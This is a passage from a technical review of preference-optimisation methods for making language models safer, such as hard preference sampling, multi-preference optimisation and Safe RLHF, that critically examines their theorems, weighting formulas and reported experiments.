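Changing the difficulty during training has some precedent. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024), a paper on detecting implicit hate speech, describes earlier work that sampled negatives "neither too hard nor too easy" and found that changing the range during training can help. This supports a gradual schedule but doesn't settle whether the hardest examples are the right ones for safety.

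Labels would offer another way to use near-misses. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* uses class labels to ensure that nearby negatives belong to a different class. A safety version could sample only from responses that annotators have marked as harmful. With $\gamma = 1$, it would choose C 73 per cent of the time and D 27 per cent, and would never choose B. B could still lose to A in a separate comparison of usefulness.

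### What the theorems establish

Zou and colleagues support the method with two main theoretical results. The first concerns how much data training needs. For $m$ prompts with $n$ responses each, it puts an upper limit on the distance between the parameters that training finds and the ideal parameters, which reproduce human preferences exactly:

$$\text{hard preference sampling: } O\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt m}\right) \qquad \text{full ranking: } O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

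The notation $O(\cdot)$ gives the rate of growth and leaves out constants. The limit on the error falls with the square root of $m$, so with five responses per prompt, and ignoring constants, the full-ranking loss would need about 25 times as many prompts to reach the same limit.

The proof assumes that implicit rewards stay within fixed limits and vary smoothly, at a limited rate, as the parameters change. It also assumes that the ideal parameters lie within a bounded region. DPO's implicit reward has no built-in limit, because a response's probability can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so the first assumption holds only if training doesn't push that probability too low.

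Even under these assumptions, the result compares only upper limits on the two errors, so it doesn't prove Zou and colleagues' conclusion that the loss with the lower limit has the smaller error. There is also reason to doubt that conclusion, because a full ranking contains the first choice and further information. If raters really follow the Plackett–Luce model, then with enough data the full-ranking loss should be at least as accurate as a loss that uses only the first choice. The gap between the two limits may come largely from how the proofs bound each loss.

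The second result concerns the gap between the preferred response and its closest rival. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, Zou and colleagues argue, the weighted average approaches a worst case that contains only the rejected response with the highest reward. If the number of rejected responses also grows very large, the $e^{\hat r_{\mathrm A}}$ in the denominator becomes negligible. Leaving out a constant, the loss is then

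$$-\Big(\hat r_{\mathrm A} - \max_{i\neq\mathrm A}\hat r_i\Big)$$

Minimising this loss means making the smallest gap between A and any rejected response as large as possible. That would be useful because D would have to end at least that far below A, but it doesn't require D to fall below B. If A, B, C and D have implicit rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, raising D's reward to 2 leaves the smallest gap at 1, so the worst-case loss stays the same.

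The step to the worst case is also weak because the proof treats the reward model's scores and the language model's implicit rewards as interchangeable. The weights $q_i$ come from the former, while the maximum is over the latter. If training has accidentally raised D's implicit reward above B's but the reward model still scores B higher, a very large $\gamma$ selects B even though D is the worst case. The guarantee then fails where safety would depend on it. In any case, $\gamma$ never exceeds 5 in the experiments and is below zero for half the schedule.

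### The experiments

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model, on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with up to 100 ranked responses per prompt. They tried the weighting with DPO and four other preference losses (EXO, IPO, SPPO and NCA), comparing it each time with pairwise and full-ranking versions.

Their main measure is the reward margin on test pairs, without the factor $\beta$. A negative figure means that the rejected responses gained ground.

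| Loss | HH-RLHF: full ranking | HH-RLHF: pairs | HH-RLHF: hard preference sampling | PKU-SafeRLHF: full ranking | PKU-SafeRLHF: pairs | PKU-SafeRLHF: hard preference sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.795 | 0.349 | 2.723 | −6.852 | −5.441 | −5.359 |
| EXO | −0.724 | 0.816 | 1.079 | −5.455 | −5.553 | −5.495 |
| IPO | −5.199 | −0.382 | −0.321 | −66.337 | −23.070 | −21.607 |
| SPPO | −7.630 | −0.978 | −0.969 | −67.474 | −13.442 | −5.273 |
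| NCA | −5.760 | −1.702 | −0.822 | −70.910 | −5.135 | −5.109 |

Hard preference sampling has the best margin in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is EXO on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the full ranking does slightly better. Many of the differences from the pairwise loss are tiny, and the table gives no error ranges, so it's unclear how many would recur in a second training run.

The headline result is for DPO on HH-RLHF, where hard preference sampling reached a margin of 2.723. This means the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one rose about fifteenfold on average, compared with about 40 per cent for training on pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with explicit safety labels, both methods moved the model in the wrong direction by almost the same amount. The odds of the preferred response fell by a factor of about 213 with hard preference sampling and 231 with pairs.

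The full-ranking runs used only five responses per prompt, and this smaller pool may explain part of the gap between them and the other methods. At the start of training, the full-ranking loss pushes the runner-up upwards about two-thirds as hard as the winner with five responses, but almost as hard as the winner with 100. When Zou and colleagues limited the other methods to five responses as well, the DPO margins on HH-RLHF were 0.600 for hard preference sampling and 0.166 for pairs. Both are still above the full ranking's −0.795, but by much less than in the headline figures.

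Larger pools helped the new method far more than the pairwise loss:

| Responses per prompt | Pairs | Hard preference sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 0.227 | 0.822 |
| 50 | 0.279 | 1.645 |
| 100 | 0.349 | 2.723 |

This fits the near-miss argument, because a larger pool is likely to contain closer rivals to the winner. It also fits the other explanation, because the constant $\log N$ grows from 1.4 to 4.6 over the same range. The ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) vary the pool size and $\beta$ but not $\gamma$. A run that drew opponents at random but kept everything else the same would show whether the near-misses matter.

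The result also depends on $\beta$. At the usual 0.1, hard preference sampling's margin is 2.37 higher than that of pairs. At 0.25 the gain shrinks to 0.06 and both methods' margins are negative, and at 1 hard preference sampling is marginally worse. At 0.1, hard preference sampling also moved the model further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 11.8 on the preferred responses against 8.5 for pairs. Some of its larger margin may come from this shift rather than from telling responses apart better.

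To test whether the gains carry over, Zou and colleagues trained on each dataset and tested on the other. With DPO, when they trained on HH-RLHF and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, hard preference sampling had a margin of 5.725, compared with 1.346 for pairs and 0.144 for full rankings. In the other direction, the margins were −4.816, −5.053 and −5.122, respectively. Hard preference sampling usually did best, but with NCA it did worse than pairs on HH-RLHF, at −5.378 compared with −4.673.

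In the transfer tests, with both DPO and hard preference sampling, the model trained on HH-RLHF had a positive margin on both test sets, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF had a negative margin on both, including its own. The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of weighting, and something went wrong in training on PKU-SafeRLHF for every loss. Zou and colleagues take the transfer results as evidence that the method's safety benefits generalise, but this odd pattern makes that hard to accept.

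The saving in computing time is clearer. Fine-tuning took 64 GPU hours with hard preference sampling, about as long as with pairs and well under half the time for full rankings. A simple explanation is that hard preference sampling processes two responses per prompt instead of five, and the time falls by roughly the same factor. Zou and colleagues say that the saving validates their first theorem, but that theorem is about the number of prompts, not computing time. The GPU hours don't include generating and scoring 100 responses for each prompt.

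### Does a larger margin mean a safer model?

Zou and colleagues report a significant reduction in harmful content, but they infer this from a larger margin and do not measure harmful output directly. The margin is a poor substitute for direct measurement, for several reasons.

The rejected response in a test pair may not be harmful. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, it was usually rejected because it was less useful, so a model can widen its margin there by getting better at ordinary assistance. Even when the rejected response is harmful, the margin measures only the change since training began. If the harmful answer was initially a thousand times more likely than the good one, a fifteenfold improvement would still leave it about 67 times more likely. The margin can also grow while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster, and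 lowering the probability of a near-miss can itself damage good answers.

Percentage gains make the results look better than they are. Zou and colleagues report that the DPO margin on HH-RLHF improved by 442.51 per cent, from −0.795 to 2.723. The calculation divides the gain of 3.518 by the size of the starting value, so the same gain would be about 3,500 per cent from −0.1 and about 50 per cent from −7. With SPPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, the margin improves by 61 per cent compared with training on pairs, although the rejected responses are still gaining relative to the preferred ones. The averages in the paper's summary, 89 per cent for fine-tuning and 83 per cent for transfer, have the same problem because so many of the baselines are negative.

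The win rates are more informative because they compare text that the models produced. Zou and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, score the responses. Hard preference sampling won 58.7 per cent of its comparisons with the pairwise loss on HH-RLHF and lost 13.6 per cent, with the rest tied. On PKU-SafeRLHF it won 56.1 per cent and lost 11.2 per cent. It won more often against the model from before preference training, at 63.9 per cent on HH-RLHF and 67.1 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF.

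That is good evidence that Qwen strongly favoured the new method's answers over the pairwise ones, but a separate reward model scored the pairwise ones slightly higher. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it gave hard preference sampling 0.407, the pairwise method 0.417 and the original model 0.406.

Neither judgement measures safety alone. Qwen scored each answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and clarity, and Zou and colleagues do not report the safety scores separately. If the four criteria count equally, an answer with 1 out of 5 for safety and full marks for everything else averages 4.0. A completely safe answer that scores 3.5 on each of the other three criteria averages 3.9, so it would rank lower.

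They also sampled five responses per method and reported the best one for each metric. This is a serious weakness in a safety test. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in five and the metric scores that answer below the others, it will almost never appear in the results. Reporting the worst of the five would be more informative about safety.

In a user study with 30 prompts, human raters scored answers on the same four criteria without knowing which model had written them. Blind rating is a sensible precaution, but 30 prompts are too few to find rare failures. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 20 would give no harmful answers to 30 prompts about a fifth of the time.

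The experiments indicate that hard preference sampling takes little more compute than pairwise training and usually separates preferred from rejected responses slightly better, with a large gain in a few settings. They don't show that the weighting makes a model less harmful, because they lack a direct test, which would count harmful answers to a large set of dangerous prompts and refusals on a set of harmless ones. The formula also gives no reason to expect less harm when the near-misses are safe. If the aim is to push hardest against dangerous answers that already score badly, the opposite rule, which gives more weight to large score gaps, looks like the more natural choice.

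## Weighting by score gap: more weight on the worst responses

Several methods already give extra weight to responses that score far below the rest. The main example is multi-preference optimisation, which Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues at Microsoft and the Indian Institute of Science developed in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024). It compares a set of accepted responses with a set of rejected ones and gives the most weight to those that score furthest from the average. Among the factory manager's responses, it pushes hardest against D, as a safety rule should, but only because D has the lowest score. A small change in the scores can make the method promote C.

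### Comparing two sets of responses

For each prompt, a scoring model or a set of ratings gives every response a number. Responses that score above the average for that prompt form the accepted set, and the others form the rejected set. A response can therefore lose to the best answer and still count as accepted. The loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MPO}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{accepted}} w_i\,e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j} w_j\,e^{\hat r_j}}, \qquad w_i = e^{\alpha\,|s_i-\bar s|}$$

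where $s_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar s$ is the average score, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the scores matter. The sum in the denominator runs over both sets. When $\alpha$ is zero, every response has the same weight.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a model learns most from unusually good and unusually bad responses, while scores close to the average are more likely to reflect noise. But the weights only set how much each response counts relative to other responses to the same prompt. With one accepted and one rejected response, both are equally far from their average, so the weights cancel and leave the ordinary DPO loss, however large the score gap. The weighting would therefore change nothing on the original pairs in HH-RLHF.

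### What the weights do to the four responses

With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5. A and B are accepted and C and D are rejected, which happens to match the boundary between safe and harmful. At equal implicit rewards, the derivatives are as follows, with a positive number meaning that training pushes the response down:

| Weighting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha = 0$) | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
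| Distance from the average ($\alpha = 1$) | −0.37 | −0.13 | +0.13 | +0.37 |
| Signed difference from the average ($\alpha = 1$) | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

The weighted loss pushes D down 2.7 times as hard as C and pushes the harmless B up. Hard preference sampling with a positive $\gamma$ would put most of its weight on pushing B down.

The extra push on D doesn't last, because the push on a rejected response weakens as its implicit reward falls. Once D's implicit reward is 1 lower than C's, the two pushes are equal, and beyond that gap C gets the stronger push. In effect, the weight makes D fall further than C. Without a limit on training, the loss keeps falling as the probability of every rejected response approaches zero, whatever the weights, so the scores mainly affect which responses fall first.

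The last row of the table comes from a discrepancy in the paper. The main text uses the distance from the average, but one appendix uses the signed difference, $s_i - \bar s$, which is negative for bad responses, so that version pushes the worst response down least. The printed code follows the main text, but it first divides the scores by a constant and then multiplies the distance by $\beta$, which was 0.01 in the listed runs. The recommended constant is 0.1 in one place in the appendices and 10 in another. With these values, D's initial push on the factory manager's scores would be only 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent stronger than C's, respectively. A scoring model with a wider range would give larger differences.

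Using the average as the boundary creates a more basic problem for safety, because a bad response can be accepted when another is worse. Suppose the scoring model gives D −3 instead of 0. The average drops to 0.75, so C, which scores 1, is now accepted and gets a derivative of −0.07. Training then promotes C, the excuse for delaying an inspection, because D's score fell. If every response to a prompt is harmful, the ones that score above average are still accepted.

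### What the experiments measured

Gupta and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions, each with four responses from different models, rated by GPT-4 from 0 to 10. In other experiments, the model being trained wrote five new responses per prompt. The Skywork reward model scored these, and the two best and two worst formed the sets.

The main results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 general questions, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage:

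| Starting model and responses | DPO | Best response against all others | Sets, unweighted | Sets, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, existing responses | 16.6% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, existing responses | 16.9% | 17.3% | 18.4% | 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, its own responses | 26.8% | not reported | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its own responses | 40.3% | not reported | 49.0% | 52.1% |

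Comparing the best response against all the others, as in the first-choice loss, did worse than DPO on one model and slightly better on the other. Both versions with several accepted responses did better. This suggests that much of the gain comes from no longer pushing down good runners-up, which supports the earlier worry about near-misses that should have been preferred.

The evidence for the weights themselves is weaker. They added 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points, and the reported standard errors for the two Instruct models are about 1.3 to 1.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, weighting lowered the Mistral score from 13.2 to 12.8 and raised the Llama score from 18.4 to 18.5. The large improvement over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct should also be treated with caution, because Gupta and colleagues took the DPO figure from an earlier paper instead of training that baseline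 themselves.

Their theorem doesn't support the weights either. It shows that the error in a learned attribute, such as the typical length of a good answer, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of accepted responses per prompt. This supports using more responses. It also assumes that the responses are independent samples of acceptable answers, which the top two responses from a scored list are not.

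None of these benchmarks measures harmful output.

### Earlier ways of using scores

Score gaps were used before multi-preference optimisation. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song et al., 2023) introduced PRO, which uses the same sequence of choices as Plackett–Luce. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, PRO also multiplies each losing response's average log-probability per token by its score gap from the winner. The aim was to push clearly bad responses down harder than those that scored almost as well as the winner.

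The formula doesn't always put more weight on the worst responses. A larger multiplier strengthens the push on a response, but because log-probabilities are negative, it also shrinks that response's share of the denominator. If the factory manager's four responses all have the same average log-probability per token, the first choice pushes D harder than B, the near-miss, only when the typical token has a probability above about 58 per cent. Below that, it pushes B harder.

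In Song and co-authors' own tests, the score-based adjustment improved results only slightly. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) also found a benefit, but the benefit shrank when the team added its own constraint to the ranking loss.

*LiPO* (2024) borrowed its approach from search engines, where a mistake near the top of the results matters more than one near the bottom. Its main version, LiPO-λ, applies the DPO loss to every pair in a list and weights each pair by

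$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $G_i$ is a gain that depends on the response's score and $\tau_i$ is its place in the model's current ranking. If the gains equal the factory manager's scores and the model already ranks the responses correctly, A against D gets 4.6 times the weight of A against B. It also gets about 25 times the weight of C against D. The rule therefore favours large gaps that involve the best answer, and spends little effort on deciding which of two harmful answers is worse.

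*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the estimated probability $\hat p$ that a rater prefers one response to the other. It multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss by $2\hat p - 1$, which also scales the push. If the scores follow Bradley–Terry, the factor is 0.91 for A against D, 0.46 for A against B and zero for a tie. The team simulated these probabilities with another language model and reported the clearest gains on data where most preferences were held with only moderate confidence. The choice between emphasising large and small gaps matters most on such data.

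### Choosing a few responses to reject

To save compute, *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) trains on only the highest-scoring response and a small number of rejected ones. Its simplest rule is to reject the lowest-scoring responses. If it were rejecting two, it would choose C and D and leave B out of training.

Under that rule, if ten responses are gibberish and one gives dangerous instructions in fluent prose, the gibberish may score lowest and fill every place, leaving out the dangerous response. A second rule groups responses by meaning and rejects the lowest-scoring response in each group, so the dangerous response is more likely to be selected if it differs from the others. It may still be missed if it reads much like A and is grouped with a lower-scoring response.

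The most elaborate rule, Opt-Select, assumes that pushing one response down also makes similar text less likely, so it chooses rejected responses that lie close to as much low-scoring text as possible. It weights each response in proportion to $e^{\bar r-r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the average. The scores run from 0 to 1, so even a catastrophic response gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the best one, which is too little to dominate the selection.

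Selection and weighting can also work against each other. The loss printed in *AMPO* uses the signed difference from the average, so if C and D have both been selected, the initial push on D is weaker than the push on C.

### The case for small gaps

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues for the reverse. If a pair has a large gap, the model can easily learn which response is better, and further training risks making it overconfident. Small gaps contain the distinctions that it still needs to learn. Rho trains a reward model to estimate the margin $h$ for each pair, then multiplies the DPO loss by

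$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

where the coefficient $c$ is above 1 for small margins and below 1 for large ones. Suppose $c$ is 2 for A against B and 0.5 for A against D. The weights are then 1.20 and 0.86, so the comparison with harmless B gets more weight than the comparison with D.

The formula also gives less weight to raters' labels that disagree with the reward model. If a rater preferred B to A, contrary to the reward model, the margin for that record is −1 and its weight falls to 0.44. With enough data, the model would learn a gap of 2 between A and B instead of 1, and much of the amplification comes from discounting these labels.

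Large gaps shrink much less. When the reward model strongly contradicts a label, Rho sets the weight to 1 to prevent unstable updates. If we work through the loss with this cap and treat the same scores as the true rewards, the ideal gap between A and D falls only from 3 to about 2.85. In practice, the method increases small gaps more than it reduces large ones.

Rho tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a language model as judge. The main measure was the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, on 1,000 held-out pairs. The method beat DPO by 31 to 35 points and beat β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of examples, by 2 to 11.

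An ablation compared partial versions of the method with the original model. DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 per cent. Only reducing the weight of large gaps raised this to between 48 and 52 per cent, while only amplifying small gaps raised it to between 80 and 83 per cent. This is strong evidence for giving near-misses more weight in summarisation, where the worse summary is often slightly less accurate or complete. It doesn't show that giving small gaps more weight teaches a model to avoid dangerous instructions.

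The results don't show whether favouring large or small score gaps is better in general. Multi-preference optimisation showed modest gains from favouring outliers on general questions, and Rho found larger gains from favouring small gaps on summaries, but they used different models and comparisons. A direct test would train models with each rule on the same scored responses and count their harmful answers.

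### The least certain labels

Near-misses are informative because their outcome is hard to predict. Under Bradley–Terry, the statistical information one label provides about the size of a gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0.20 for A against B and 0.05 for A against D. But the same unpredictability makes it hard to tell a mistaken label from a difference of opinion.

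Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, put a number on this problem. Suppose someone already knows the true reward margin $d$ and has to decide whether a single label is intact or reversed, with both equally likely beforehand. Even the best possible test is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Under Bradley–Terry, a rater prefers B to A 27 per cent of the time and D to A 5 per cent of the time, while two responses with equal scores are each preferred 50 per cent of the time. A label that prefers B to A may therefore be a mistake or an ordinary choice under the model. To identify every reversed label with confidence, the margins have to grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons that logarithm is about 9.9, and a margin of that size corresponds to odds of 20,000 to one.

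Their October 2026 method gives each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label counts as in DPO, at one half it has no effect, and at 0 the method treats it as reversed. A comparison keeps full weight unless the model's preference strongly contradicts the label, in which case the weight falls. Most near-misses with doubtful labels therefore stay at full weight, because one label gives too little evidence to correct them.

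This method works well when the errors are obvious. In simulations where only comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5 had reversed labels, it flagged 95 per cent of the reversals and 0.8 per cent of the correct labels. It did worse in language-model training. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with up to 30 per cent of the labels reversed. The method found only about 30 per cent of the reversals, and at least half of its flags were wrong.

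Reliability weighting still protected overall quality. With 30 per cent of labels reversed, DPO won 34.5 per cent of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the original labels, while the reliability-weighted model won 55.1 per cent. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did about equally well. However, the experiment reversed labels at random, whereas human mistakes may be concentrated among near-misses, where reliability weighting has the least effect.

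A label that strongly contradicts the model's preference can be correct, which matters for safety. If the model favours a fluent but dangerous answer and a careful rater marks it down, the correct label looks like an error, and the method may reduce its weight. Several independent judgements of the same pair would help with both problems, since the theoretical limit applies when each comparison has one annotation.

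Multi-preference optimisation avoids some of the noise by giving little weight to responses near the average, but a small scoring error can still reverse the direction in which training pushes a response. B is accepted if its score is just above the average and rejected if it is just below.

### When the score does not measure harm

All of these rules depend on what the score represents. Suppose the scoring model gives A a score of 3, C a score of 1, and both B and D a score of 0, B because it is useless and D because it is dangerous. With $\alpha = 1$, multi-preference optimisation pushes B and D down equally, at +0.20 each, and the mildly harmful C by only +0.07. In LiPO-λ and PRO, the gap from A to B is also the same as the gap from A to D. Rho's method gives both pairs the same weight, and an AMPO rule that rejects the lowest scorers has no basis for prioritising either B or D.

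A scorer that rewards usefulness can do worse. If it scores C at 2 and B at 1, multi-preference optimisation puts the harmful C in the accepted set and the harmless B in the rejected set. Increasing $\alpha$ wouldn't correct this, because both scores are equally far from the average and the responses are in the wrong sets.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias in the scores could affect which responses the method accepts. In *AMPO*, they also say that choosing the lowest scorers can work well when the score reliably identifies bad behaviour. A general quality score can't guarantee this, because a response can score low for many reasons. Pushing D down harder than an equally low-scoring B requires a separate judgement of harm.

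## Safe RLHF and BFPO: judging harm separately from helpfulness

Two methods train on separate judgements of harm and helpfulness. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses both scores in reinforcement learning. Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO) combines both judgements in a single loss and, like DPO, trains directly on pairs of responses. Both papers reported large falls in harmful output, although the ablations in the BFPO paper suggest that the safety labels explain only part of its gain.

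### Why harm is not a low grade of helpfulness

One reason to label harm separately from helpfulness is that the more helpful answer to a request can also be the more harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other is more harmful, but it is also more helpful because it follows the instruction more completely and has a better structure.

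A rater who can give only one ranking has to settle this conflict, and the ranking doesn't show how they did it. If they put usefulness first, training favours the harmful answer, as it did with C in the ranking A, C, B, D.

The two kinds of loss also differ in what can make up for them. A manager who gets the vague answer B can ask a follow-up question, and a model that is a little vague about water bills may still be better overall if it is excellent at accounting. But if D leads someone to poison a town's water, good accounting advice doesn't make up for the harm. A single reward measures both losses on the same scale, so training a model to maximise its average reward can trade an occasional D for enough usefulness elsewhere.

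Separate scores can still be traded against each other, because training eventually has to combine them. Suppose the combined score is usefulness minus $\lambda$ times harm. If usefulness has no upper limit, a useful enough harmful response can outscore a harmless one, however large $\lambda$ is. If usefulness is limited, a large enough $\lambda$ can prevent this. For example, if usefulness runs from 0 to 10 and every harmful response has a harm score of at least 1, any $\lambda$ above 10 puts all harmful responses below all harmless ones.

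Giving safety absolute priority is harder to defend when harm is a matter of probability. A's advice about reusing rinse water might damage equipment if the manager misapplies it. The rule would rank a refusal above A if A carried even slightly more risk, and almost every useful answer is at least slightly riskier than a refusal.

Refusal can also do harm, since a manager who gets no help may break the discharge rules out of ignorance. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, uses a grading guide in which an unexplained refusal scores zero for harmlessness. The guide also weights helpfulness and harmlessness according to the request. Only helpfulness counts for a completely harmless request, both count equally for a borderline one, and only harmlessness counts for the most dangerous.

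For Llama 2, Meta rewarded each response with either its safety score or its helpfulness score. According to Zhang and colleagues, it used the safety score if the prompt carried a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A response that scores below 0.15 for safety therefore gets no credit for being helpful, but one just above that threshold gets full credit if its prompt has no safety tag. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, similarly averages helpfulness only over responses already graded safe.

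Separate labels for harm and helpfulness don't settle how much helpfulness to give up to avoid a given harm. But they let a developer choose that trade-off, inspect it and change it without collecting the data again. With a single overall ranking, each rater has already made the trade-off, and different raters may have made it differently.

### The cost model in Safe RLHF

For Safe RLHF, annotators gave each response a safety label and compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores.

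If $y_+$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

$$\ell_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_+)-C(y_-)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_+\,C(y_+)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_-\,C(y_-)\big)$$

where $C$ is the cost, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

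Dai and colleagues explain the extra terms with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary of safety and has a cost of zero. Each safety label then works like an extra comparison between the real response and the imaginary one. This gives the cost scale a fixed zero, which a reward learned only from comparisons between real responses lacks.

Suppose annotators label C and D harmful and judge D the worse of the two, and both start with a cost of zero. The comparison pushes D's cost up and C's down, each with a strength of 0.5, and the labels push both up with the same strength. D's cost therefore rises with a strength of 1, while C's initially stays at zero. As the gap grows, the comparison weakens and C's cost also rises above zero. The labels pull the costs of A and B below zero, so B can lose every comparison with A and still count as safe.

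The sign of the cost is more informative than its size because the size, like a reward margin, reflects how consistently annotators agree, not how much harm an answer could do. The model also makes mistakes. It put 96 per cent of test responses on the correct side of the boundary in the first round of training and about 85 per cent in the next two, and it ordered roughly three-quarters of pairs correctly.

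### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Dai and colleagues first state the aim in a strict form, which is to maximise average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. No amount of usefulness could then pay for a harmful answer. But reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule for every response that a model might produce, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

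$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le 0,\qquad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward, and $d$ sets how far below zero the average cost must be. The team set $d$ to 0 in the first round and 3 in the later ones.

This change makes the strict rule much weaker. Suppose A has a cost of −4 and D a cost of 6. With a limit of zero, a model could give D in 40 per cent of its answers and A in the rest. With a limit of −3, it could still give D in 10 per cent. The average also covers different prompts, so very safe answers to ordinary questions can offset harmful answers to dangerous ones.

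To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

At any given moment the language model is maximising reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, so $\lambda$ is the price of harm in units of reward. If D has a reward of 4 and A a reward of 3, D has the higher combined score only when $\lambda$ is below 0.1. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the price:

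$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\eta\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of each step. With the later rounds' $\eta$ of 0.04, a price of 1 rises to 1.08 when the average cost is 2 above the limit and falls to 0.92 when it is 2 below. Once the model is safe enough on average, the pressure for further safety weakens, which should help to prevent over-refusal.

The team compared this with seven fixed weights on harm, between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. A fixed weight combines the two scores in the same way, so Safe RLHF's advantage must come from finding a suitable weight or from changing it during training. A finer search between the seven values might have closed some of the gap.

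Both parts of the cost model seem to matter. When Safe RLHF used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

### What Safe RLHF achieved and what it required

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's first LLaMA model, and ran the whole process three times to produce a model called Beaver-v3. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's responses harmful and 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. When people compared the two models' responses, Beaver-v3 led by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Elo is a rating system from chess, and these leads correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons.

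That is a large improvement, but the starting model gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts. The team built the test set itself, partly from its own attacks on the models, so the 2.45 per cent may not hold for unfamiliar attacks.

In a more direct test of separate labels, annotators compared the first-round responses by a single overall preference, and the team trained a model on these preferences in the usual way. Its helpfulness rose notably, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This supports the argument about conflicting judgements, although the training method differed as well as the labels.

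Annotators were also somewhat more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 67 per cent of safety comparisons, against 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so even the separate judgements contain a lot of noise. Annotators found it hard at first to keep the two questions apart, so the team had to write guides with examples.

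Safe RLHF takes considerable work. In each round, Dai and colleagues generated responses, collected labels, trained a reward model and a cost model as large as the language model, and ran reinforcement learning. From the second round, they also attacked the current model to find new prompts. They kept 70 of about 200 candidate annotators and rechecked at least a tenth of every batch. They call the financial cost substantial. Their method does not cover conversations longer than a single exchange.

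Later work has concentrated on adding formal guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms, which don't fit a reward model first, converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to meet the limits, including versions that exist only to collect feedback. These guarantees cover the limit as its designers wrote it, so if the limit applies to average cost, a model can satisfy it and still sometimes produce D.

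### BFPO: a target gap for each kind of pair

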